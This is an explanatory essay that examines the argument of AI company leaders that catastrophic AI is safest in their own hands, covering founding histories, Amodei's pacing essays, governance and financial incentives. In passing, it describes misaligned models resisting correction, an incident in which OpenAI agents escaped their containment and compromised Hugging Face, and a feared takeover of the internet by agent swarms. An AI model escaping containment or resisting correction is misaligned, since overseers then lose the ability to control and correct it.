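# Apocalyptic possessiveness: how developers of catastrophic-risk technologies justify their own control over them

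## What the argument is and where it appears

People who build technologies that could cause mass harm often argue that the technology is coming whatever they do, and that it is safest in their own hands. Physicists gave a version of this argument for the atomic bomb, and several companies now give one for artificial intelligence. In an April 2026 blog post, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described the desire for control that accompanies this argument. *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*, a PC Gamer article, quotes him as saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match human intelligence, has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". In *The Lord of the Rings*, the ring lets its wearer dominate others and corrupts most of those who touch it. Altman compared the ring to the "totalizing philosophy" of being the one to control AGI,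 not to AGI itself.

Altman published the post hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, and a few days after *The New Yorker* published a critical profile of him. He was also about to face Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, in court. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes him as being proud that he refused Musk the "unilateral control" Musk wanted over the company.

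Altman was hardly a neutral witness, and the metaphor had been applied to him before. At the TED conference in 2025, the interviewer, Chris Anderson, showed a picture of the Ring and asked Altman about Musk's claim that it had corrupted him. According to *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI cutting corners on safety*, a critical commentary on the interview, Anderson noted that the charge might fit Musk too, and Altman asked for examples. The commentary offered eight, among them OpenAI's move away from its non-profit structure and Altman's return after the board had dismissed him. Musk and Altman have each accused the other of wanting the Ring, and an outsider can do little with these accusations except examine the reasons that people in their position give.

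"Apocalyptic possessiveness" is a descriptive label, not an established term. It applies when a developer holds that a technology could kill very large numbers of people or permanently disempower humanity, and treats this danger as a reason why it should be the one to build and control the technology. The closest published description is probably *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025), an essay about technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Bucar (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, uses the theological term "eschatology" for tech leaders' beliefs about the future, and argues that these beliefs shape how companies develop AI behind closed doors.

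The label should not be read as a diagnosis of motive, because whether a builder is sincere, whether the danger is real and whether the builder should hold control are separate questions. A sincere builder can be wrong about the danger and a cynical one can be right, and being both sincere and right does not by itself justify control. The same questions arise in research on dangerous pathogens and in solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away. AI is the main case because its developers make the argument most openly and are acting on it now.

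### What the companies are building, and why some of them fear it

A frontier AI company trains the most capable AI models of its time. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, in a neural network, first until the network predicts text well and then until it does useful tasks in ways its trainers reward. Engineers choose the data and the rewards but don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, and they can't yet determine from the parameters what a model will do in every situation. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision.

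As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest publicly available models, and Meta competes with them. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind, but they lead in open-weight models, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run or change them.

The companies aim to build much more than chatbots. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* lists among its goals a personal AGI for everyone on Earth and an automated AI researcher. It says that by March 2028, AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI and means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual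 work.

The fear of catastrophe starts from the problem of alignment, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Because trainers shape behaviour through rewards, a model may learn a goal that earned reward in training but differs from what the trainers intended. A capable system with the wrong goal would have some reason to resist correction, since correction would stop it from reaching that goal. If the system is much cleverer than the people watching it, they may not notice until it is too late to intervene. AI that does AI research makes this worse, because each model helps build its successor and people have less time to find mistakes between models.

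Some developers think that even successful alignment might not be enough to keep AI under human control. In a statement of 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Axios reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. A month earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised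 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident is evidence that containment fails, but much weaker evidence about extinction. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate one. Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* rejects the whole scenario as a story that the AI industry has imposed.

### Five premises for building

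The argument for building such a thing despite the danger is the careful-builder argument. Its holders rarely set it out in full, but it has five premises:

1. The technology is very dangerous.
2. Someone will build it soon.
3. Some of the likely builders are worse than others, and their success would be much more dangerous.
4. We are more careful than they are.
5. Being first, or at least in the lead, lets us reduce the danger.

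Conclusion: we should build it.

The conclusion needs all five. (A company can of course build AI for profit, or for the sake of medicine. Those are other justifications, and they stand or fall separately.)

If AI is not very dangerous, being careful gives nobody a special claim to build it, and OpenAI is in the same position as any other software company. If AI is dangerous but nobody else will build it soon, a developer creates the danger by building it and could prevent it by abstaining. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was rejecting this second possibility when he said, in remarks reported by Axios, that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Even if a rival would eventually build it, but the nearest one is ten years away, building now uses up ten years in which people could have worked on alignment.

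A developer's claim that some rivals are worse needs different evidence from its claim to be more careful, though the two can look like the same claim. Establishing that a reckless rival exists requires evidence about other people's laboratories, budgets and intentions. The developer's claim to be careful depends on its own conduct, and it has to hold on the day of a hard decision, when investors are waiting and a competitor is about to release something. If the developer is right about the rival but wrong about itself, taking the rival's place leaves the danger about as great as before.

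The remaining claim is about the lead. If a careful company develops the technology first, and a reckless one develops it four months later and does exactly what it would have done anyway, the careful company has achieved nothing for safety. A lead helps only if the leader can use it, for example to do safety work, find methods that the others will copy, persuade governments to act, or stop the others.

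An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose that without the careful company there is an 80% chance that somebody builds the technology, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. The total risk is 16%. Now the careful company joins. Its own system would carry only a 10% risk, but its entry makes it certain that somebody will succeed, and the extra competition makes its rivals rush, which raises the risk from their systems to 25%. If the careful company has a 50% chance of winning the race, the total risk rises to 17.5%, even though the company is much more careful than its rivals. If it has a 90% chance of winning, the total falls to 11.5%. The example doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth.

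### What control needs in addition

Even if all five premises are true, they only support a conclusion about building the technology. Whoever controls a technology of this kind decides who may use it and for what, when to release it, and whether to go on to something stronger, and these decisions affect billions of people who had no say in them. To conclude "we should control it", the argument needs the further premise that being the most careful builder, or the first, entitles a person or company to hold that power over others. Technical caution doesn't confer that right, just as being the best reactor engineers in a country doesn't entitle people to decide whether it will have nuclear power.

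If anything, progress on alignment widens the gap. An AI system that reliably does what its developer intends protects the world from the system's mistaken goals, but it also makes the developer more powerful.

In the April post Altman rejected the further premise, at least in its strong form. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted his line that "power cannot be too concentrated". The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* quoted his remedy, which is to share the technology widely "and for no one to have the ring", by empowering individuals and keeping the democratic system in control. Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to be "a voice and a stakeholder" without having all the power, but a company could meet that standard and still keep most of the power. PC Gamer questioned why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder if the goal is democracy.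 Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* interpreted OpenAI's conduct in Illinois as a company writing rules to limit its own accountability.

Altman came back to the question in October 2026, this time in front of employees. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* broke the story, and Long Yue (龙玥), in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, gives a detailed account of it in Chinese. Each endgame puts control in a different place:

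- An international agency, on the model of the one that inspects nuclear facilities, enforces safety standards. Altman favours this.
- The main AI laboratories merge, or pool what they produce, in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and supply new models to the cooperating countries. Altman called this the "Demis" plan, after Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind.
- The first company whose AI can improve itself uses the resulting wealth to take computing power away from everyone else, and so "melts" its rivals' chips. Altman named this one after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, called it obviously bad, and said that he had included it for completeness.

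The last of these is the most extreme form of apocalyptic possessiveness, and notably, the head of a leading company described it to staff as one of the options under discussion in the industry. Altman also told them that the other two need large-scale coordination between companies or governments, and that for now OpenAI can't give way in the competition. His preferred agency faces a further obstacle, since President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme for controlling AI (quoted in Merchant, 2026, *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*).

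OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, contains the same tension. Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that they do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Until someone settles these questions, the companies decide them.

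### Four positions, and the facts that divide them

People who take part in this dispute hold, broadly, one of four positions, though some combine them.

The builders hold that careful companies should be at the frontier, because staying away would leave it to worse ones. A second group answers that this argument benefits the people who make it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich, and Merchant sees the extinction story as putting Anthropic and OpenAI in a position to maximize profit. A third group accepts the danger and concludes that nobody should be building the technology, or at least that they themselves should not. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 on such grounds, a choice that Umoh, in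 *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, contrasts with staying to change a company from within. A fourth group would give control to governments, acting alone or together, or to everyone by distributing AI widely.

Some of this disagreement is about values, above all about who may impose a risk on whom, but much of it is about facts. One question is whether a worse builder was close behind when a developer said so. Anyone who says "it is coming anyway" has to show this, and historians can check it in some past cases. Another is whether adding a more careful developer lowers the total risk or mostly speeds up the others, as in the invented example above. A third is whether the companies have kept their promises of restraint when doing so put them at a disadvantage. That is the best available test of their claim to be more careful, and it applies to Anthropic, which Hubinger believes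 "is trying its best", as much as to OpenAI or Google.

It also matters whether outsiders can inspect these companies, and whether rivals can verify one another's restraint without taking anyone's word for it. Bessent argues against pausing on the grounds that China won't pause. That argument would be much weaker if each side could see that the other had paused.

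## The builders' case in their own words

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the email, which contains most of the careful-builder argument.

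Altman left out two premises, that the technology is dangerous and that his own group would be more careful than Google. He stated the first elsewhere that year, when he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (Pillay, 2025, *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*). Instead of asserting the second, he proposed that the technology belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit" and that the people working on it earn startup-like pay. Musk was interested, and later that year the two and several others founded OpenAI.

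### Five companies and the reasons for founding them

Google mattered because it owned DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis and others founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. Hassabis's reasons for building AI don't depend on a dangerous rival. Pillay reports that Hassabis expects AI to affect society more like fire or electricity than like mobile phones. Musk worried about who would end up in charge. In a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

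OpenAI's other founders shared this fear and then applied it to Musk. The Tech Emails Files, an index of exhibits from the later lawsuit, includes their reply to Musk about Hassabis: "So do we." *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on AI and dictatorship, reports that they also worried Musk could become a dictator "if he chose to" by controlling the company that controlled AGI. The original plan had been for a small group to hold power. According to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*, Altman proposed five leaders, including Musk and himself, and Musk agreed.

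Beating Google would also be expensive. Altman and Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook. In another email he wrote that the project needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Fortune (2024) took these messages from an OpenAI blog post, which put the nonprofit's actual donations at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The aim of being first therefore required far more money than donations brought in, and OpenAI went on to become a for-profit company.

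Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left the company at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with a group of colleagues. He explained why in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. His group had been measuring scaling laws, the regular improvement in AI systems as developers use more computation and data. They concluded that the technology would have enormous consequences, including for national security. He said OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted this forecast, but his group didn't feel the leaders took seriously the need to build the technology carefully. He described the years since as a "side-by-side experiment" in building it two different ways.

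Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, launched xAI in July 2023. He said that day, according to NBC San Diego, that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way". He had accused OpenAI and Google of ignoring the risks to humans, according to The Tribune, and he presented xAI as the builder of a "good AGI".

The newest of the five is Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, joined the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced the new company a month later, as reported in Associated Press' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*. In its founding statement, the company plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. It wants to avoid the danger of commercial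 pressure, and names no reckless rival. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever's remedy, which is to release nothing until the superintelligence is ready. He also said he meant safe "like nuclear safety", as opposed to the content moderation that internet companies call safety.

At least three of these companies began as corrections to an earlier one: OpenAI to Google, Anthropic to OpenAI, and xAI to both. Each founder could have been right about the company before. But if Amodei and Musk were right about OpenAI, then a company founded as the safer alternative became careless within a few years, and the founders of the next safer alternative need to explain why theirs won't. Amodei's complaint was that OpenAI's leaders weren't taking enough care. Taking more care wouldn't address Musk's fear about DeepMind, which was that one person would rule.

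Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 to hold it to its founding purpose, arguing that it had betrayed its nonprofit structure by becoming a for-profit corporation. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Fortune 2026). The jurors never reached the question of whether OpenAI's founders had misappropriated Musk's donations and broken promises to him to enrich themselves (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*). Musk said that he would appeal, and told his followers that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that the only question was when they had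 done it (The Free Press Journal).

So the verdict doesn't settle whether the founders meant what they wrote in 2015 or kept to it. The case is still useful because it put private correspondence on the record, though the parties had an interest in what came out. OpenAI had already published selected emails in March and December 2024, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A private email is better evidence of belief than a press release, but Altman's email of May 2015 was also a pitch to a wealthy potential backer.

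### How a careful company is supposed to lower the risk

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the argument most fully in two essays from late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on choices made by the builders and by the societies that govern them, although people often talk as if building it were a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a terrorist can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and on how well the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back, or be legally required to, when something looks wrong. Amodei adds that well-built AI will be among the best defences against carelessly built AI.

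The rest of the theory depends on the premise that developers' choices can change the odds of catastrophe. If the odds were fixed, a careful company would only add another chance of catastrophe. The premise is surely right, but choices can lower the risk only as far as the available methods allow, and Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence.

Amodei then claims that a company which builds carefully, publishes its safety work and argues for sensible rules can reduce the total risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". This is the right standard, but a demanding one, because a company could have the safest models in the industry and still fail to meet it.

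What is supposed to make the difference is a "race to the top". In a race to the bottom, each developer cuts safety for fear of losing to the others. Amodei accepts that this happens, and believes that one company's good practice can set off the opposite process, in which rivals come under pressure to match it. He stresses that he does *not* mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. (Many people assume that he does, and the assumption is natural, because "better us than them" usually means getting there first.)

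Amodei uses hiring to explain how the pressure works. He says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. When one of them accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few people have done this, the other companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media. Published work has a more direct effect because other developers can adopt a safety method, and the public can use a detailed analysis of the risks to oversee the industry better.

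Some of these channels reach further than others. A laboratory in Hangzhou can use a published method as easily as one in San Francisco, but if it doesn't compete for the same engineers, it won't hear from Amodei's recruits. Recruits and customers can also reward only what they can see, such as a published policy, and not an undisclosed decision to hold back a model.

Most of the evidence for the hiring effect is Amodei's own testimony. He gave the best public example to the Council on Foreign Relations. He said Anthropic was the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter security and safeguards as models become capable of more dangerous things, and that the other companies followed within a few months. That fits the theory, but one would also expect it if all the companies were responding to the same public alarm about AI in 2023. Adopting a policy is also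 much easier than keeping to it.

A company's effect on its rivals matters most when it is unlikely to win. In the earlier invented example, the total risk was 16% without the careful company, the risk from rivals' systems started at 20%, and the company's own system carried a 10% risk. If the company has an even chance of winning, joining lowers the total as long as the risk from rivals' systems stays below 22%, so joining can help even if it makes those systems slightly riskier. If the company has a one in ten chance, joining helps only if the risk from rivals' systems falls below about 17%. The company then has to make its rivals safer, because its own good work will probably not decide the outcome.

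Amodei says the race to the top works to some extent from behind but better from the front, because the leader can pull the others upward with more force. He acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company following this strategy therefore wants to be near the front and wants the front to move slowly. Amodei says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, and that it has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

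Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude, its AI model, by roughly six months, partly because it wasn't sure that the model was safe and partly because it didn't want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race started anyway. The episode is evidence that Anthropic was willing to accept a disadvantage for the sake of restraint, at least in 2022. It also supports the premise that somebody else will build the technology soon, and it shows how little one company's restraint achieves when nobody else joins in.

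### From "untenable" to "we must slow"

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from earlier in 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, he argued, authoritarian countries would continue, and nobody has a way to make them stop. He saw room for at most "a slight moderation", provided the democracies denied their rivals advanced chips.

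By September, Amodei had changed his mind about how much slowing was needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and progress had been drastically faster since roughly the summer. He also cited the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm, if more capable and no better aligned, might take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

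He calls the policy pacing: slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. He still thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

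Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Musk responded with "Dario is right" and repeated his belief that AGI is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down. Amodei, Musk and Altman had each founded a company on the grounds that AI was coming anyway, and they were now saying that its pace was at least partly up to them. The second premise still holds, but in a weaker form. Somebody may still build the technology, but "soon" is no longer simply a fact to which the builders must adapt.

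In November Amodei again rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. On safety, he added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The promise follows from the argument. If nobody can build the technology safely, a careful builder's system is as deadly as a reckless one's, so the careful builder gains nothing by getting there first. But the promise takes effect only if Anthropic's own leaders conclude that safe AI is impossible, and they would have to do so while running a business that depends on the opposite belief. If they thought safe AI was possible but unlikely, the company could keep going without breaking its word.

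### "Better our company" and "better our democracy"

Builders say "better us than them" about both rival companies and foreign governments, and the meaning of "us" tends to shift between the two. The two arguments need different evidence. In 2015 "them" was Google, an American company, and Altman's email contained nothing about foreign governments. When Amodei argues against a pause, "them" is chiefly the Chinese Communist Party.

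| | "Better our company" | "Better our democracy" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who builds it otherwise | Another company, soon | An authoritarian state, soon |
| Why that is worse | The other company is careless, or its owner wants too much power | The state would use AI to repress its own people and dominate others |
| Who has to deserve trust | The company's managers | The democracy's government, courts and laws |
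| What the lead is for | Getting other companies to copy safer practice | Defence, and time to build carefully |

The democracy version doesn't establish which company should build. If a careless American company would stay ahead of China just as surely as Anthropic would, either will do, and the argument gives neither a reason to race the other. The company version rests on a builder's claim to be more careful than its rivals, which is no reason to hurry because of China. A builder who wants to justify competing hard with another American firm therefore has to rely on that claim, and can't cite the urgency of staying ahead of China.

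Amodei gives the democracy version in detail. He imagines powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", tens of millions of minds more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to work far faster than people. If one state had such AI and no rival had anything comparable, it could outwit every other state. It could also watch and repress its own citizens without human officers, who might refuse orders. Since each generation of AI can help build the next, an early lead might grow until nobody could catch up. Defending against such a state would require similarly powerful AI. Amodei isn't sure that even nuclear weapons would deter it, because its AI might find the submarines that carry them.

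All of this makes it important that a democracy lead, but how fast it must go depends on the size of its lead. Amodei wrote that China was several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity. Anthropic, in a policy paper of May 2026, likewise put the democracies well ahead in computing power, which it called the most important ingredient. If that is right, it is at least as strong a reason to slow down as to hurry. Amodei himself concludes that withholding chips from China would give the democracies a buffer of a few years, which they could "spend" on building more carefully. A common legal framework could then govern competition between their own companies.

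If that plan's rules bound every company, Anthropic would have less need to set an example at the front of the field. Amodei answers that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals of this kind because there is so much money in AI. The company version is then a second-best policy for a country that won't regulate, and the case for it should weaken as regulation arrives.

The democracy version of the argument also assumes that the democracy will remain one. Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second among the actors who might use it to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party but ahead of other non-democratic countries with large data centres. He says democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as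 entirely illegitimate. A reader who doubts that a particular government would respect those limits has reason to reject this version, even if they agree with everything Amodei says about China.

### What the builders concede

Amodei lists AI companies fourth. He finds it "somewhat awkward" to say so as the head of one, but they control large data centres, train the strongest models, know best how to use them, and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash. He thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to restrain them adequately. He suggests that companies might publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware in private, and not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

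The other leaders have made similar admissions. Hassabis said in February 2025 that there was "probably too much" responsibility on the people leading the technology, and that society needed to think about new governing bodies, according to Pillay. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports Amodei's view that a small group of AI leaders, himself included, should not be in charge of the technology's future. Altman's line about nobody having the ring makes a similar point. None of the three claims that being careful entitles him to decide for everyone else, which is the premise needed to get from "we should build it" to "we should control it." They think somebody else should hold this power, and they plan to keep building in the meantime.

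Anthropic takes the same position in *Claude's Constitution*, the document it uses to shape Claude's character. Askell and Carlsmith describe the company's strategy there as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. They tie the bet to money more openly than most defences of it do. They call commercial success central to the mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

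Claude's constitution also concedes that a wiser and more coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that many "good, wise, and reasonable" people disagree with Anthropic's approach. It says the company takes full responsibility for its actions regardless of the competition around it. This matters because developers can so easily use "it was coming anyway" to disown the consequences. Anthropic trains Claude on the document, so Claude learns its maker's justification for building it, along with an apology for any unnecessary harm this has done to Claude, in case Claude's interests count.

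## The case that the argument serves those who make it

Critics of the AI companies have noticed that the people who say nobody should hold this power keep acquiring more of it. The critics don't need to claim that the executives are lying about the danger, and their case is stronger without that claim. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but still concludes that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Lennard argues that talk of extinction is convenient for the companies whatever their executives believe.

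People often run together four separate charges:

- Talk of doom advertises the product, since a machine that could kill everyone must be very capable.
- It favours rules that the leading companies can meet and smaller ones can't.
- It draws attention away from the harm that AI does now.
- It makes a choice by a few companies look like something that was going to happen anyway.

Any of these could describe an effect that nobody intended, and a statement can be both profitable and true. But a speaker's interest in making a statement affects its value as evidence. If an executive would warn about extinction whether or not he thought it likely, his warning is no evidence either way, and a listener has to ask somebody else how likely extinction is.

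### What the builders stand to gain

Anthropic's finances are the best documented, because the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the offering came to about $93.5 billion once the underwriters had bought their extra shares. Each of the seven co-founders sold about $280 million of stock and still holds about $20 billion. In October, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) had reported the lower figure in its title. All seven have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy. The pledge isn't legally binding, and a founder who honours it will keep about $4 billion.

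The co-founders of Anthropic also kept control of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares, describes a single special share that belongs to a company the co-founders organized. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to any money. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic presents this structure as a way to balance profit against a public purpose, and it may well protect the company from impatient shareholders, but it also leaves the people who make the careful-builder argument in charge.

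Anthropic's revenue reached about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's report on the company's November filing. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Figures drawn from the October filing were lower. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) counted $417 billion in computing and infrastructure leases, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put the commitments at $441 billion, and Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion. At the third quarter's rate, $895 billion is about thirteen years of revenue. Executives who have committed that much would find it very hard to stop making their product, even if they warn about it.

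OpenAI has yet to publish comparable accounts. It has also filed for a share offering, which is now expected in 2027, according to *AI* (Parekh 2026), a newsletter post about Anthropic's filing. Until then, outsiders must rely mostly on valuations and the total amounts invested. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, reported in *Artificial Power* (2025) that investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion although it had been losing about $5 billion a year. That December, O'Sullivan cited estimates of $500 billion and a $13 billion investment by Microsoft. Musk's SpaceX, which Parekh counts among the big AI offerings, raised $75 billion in the summer of 2026.

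Amazon and Google were the largest winners from Anthropic's offering, with stakes worth about $316 billion between them, more than twice what the seven founders hold together. In 2015, Altman wanted somebody to beat Google, which now profits from the success of a company that broke away from OpenAI.

Ordinary employees also have a stake. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the offering made thousands of Anthropic's staff very rich. Karpf keeps seeing advertisements for entry-level jobs there at around $400,000, and says that the company's competitors offer top engineers eight or nine figures. When several employers will pay that much, a mission helps recruits choose between them, and Amodei's story about recruits depends on this. O'Sullivan argues that safety teams also give the companies moral cover, because routine regulation looks trivial beside research on preventing extinction.

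Status is harder to measure. O'Sullivan says the executives cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", which makes them hard to replace. His best evidence is the failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Employees who had joined amid talk of saving humanity threatened to leave with him, Microsoft offered to hire them all, and board members resigned. O'Sullivan's conclusion that it was all about profit is hasty, because many of the staff may have believed that Altman's OpenAI was humanity's best chance. But the board existed to overrule the chief executive if the mission required it, and when it tried, it lost to the people with the money and the skills.

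These incentives favour some premises of the careful-builder argument more than others. People can get rich from AI without believing it could cause extinction, and the premise that AI is very dangerous is the one most likely to hurt the companies. The premises that let a worried person keep building are that somebody will build it anyway, that their own company is more careful, and that it helps to be in front, so these deserve the most suspicion.

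### Does doom sell?

The advertising charge has a precedent. Merchant cites the computer scientist John McCarthy, who said in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" because he was trying to get money for a summer study. O'Sullivan thinks talk of superintelligence now serves the same purpose on a far larger scale, since investors who believe they are funding humanity's last invention may stop asking about ordinary profits. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, points out that the companies were presenting themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed new capital.

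Companies with dangerous products have usually played down the danger. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls how American tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research instead of admitting that cigarettes caused harm. The nuclear industry, he writes, always minimized the risk of accidents. Kayser-Bril takes the AI companies' departure from this pattern as a sign that they have found a cunning new strategy, but it could equally be a sign that they mean what they say. Other people with AI to sell have followed the older pattern. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used for AI, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

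Investors didn't respond as the charge would predict, either. Lennard, a critic of the executives, notes that AI shares fell during the warnings of September 2026. Anthropic also toned down its warnings in its October prospectus, where one would expect them to be prominent if they were a sales pitch. Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary problem.

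Anthropic gave investors a milder account of the danger than it gave the public, which clears it of one charge but exposes it to another. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as making the core of the business plan "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had cited the same development as the reason everyone had to slow down.

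### Rules that suit the leaders

A company that asks for regulation may benefit from it. Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape the rules to serve themselves, and one way to do this is through rules with a fixed cost of compliance. Suppose a law required every developer to spend $50 million a year on testing. That would be less than a tenth of one per cent of income for a company with Anthropic's current revenue, but a start-up with $50 million in the bank would have to close.

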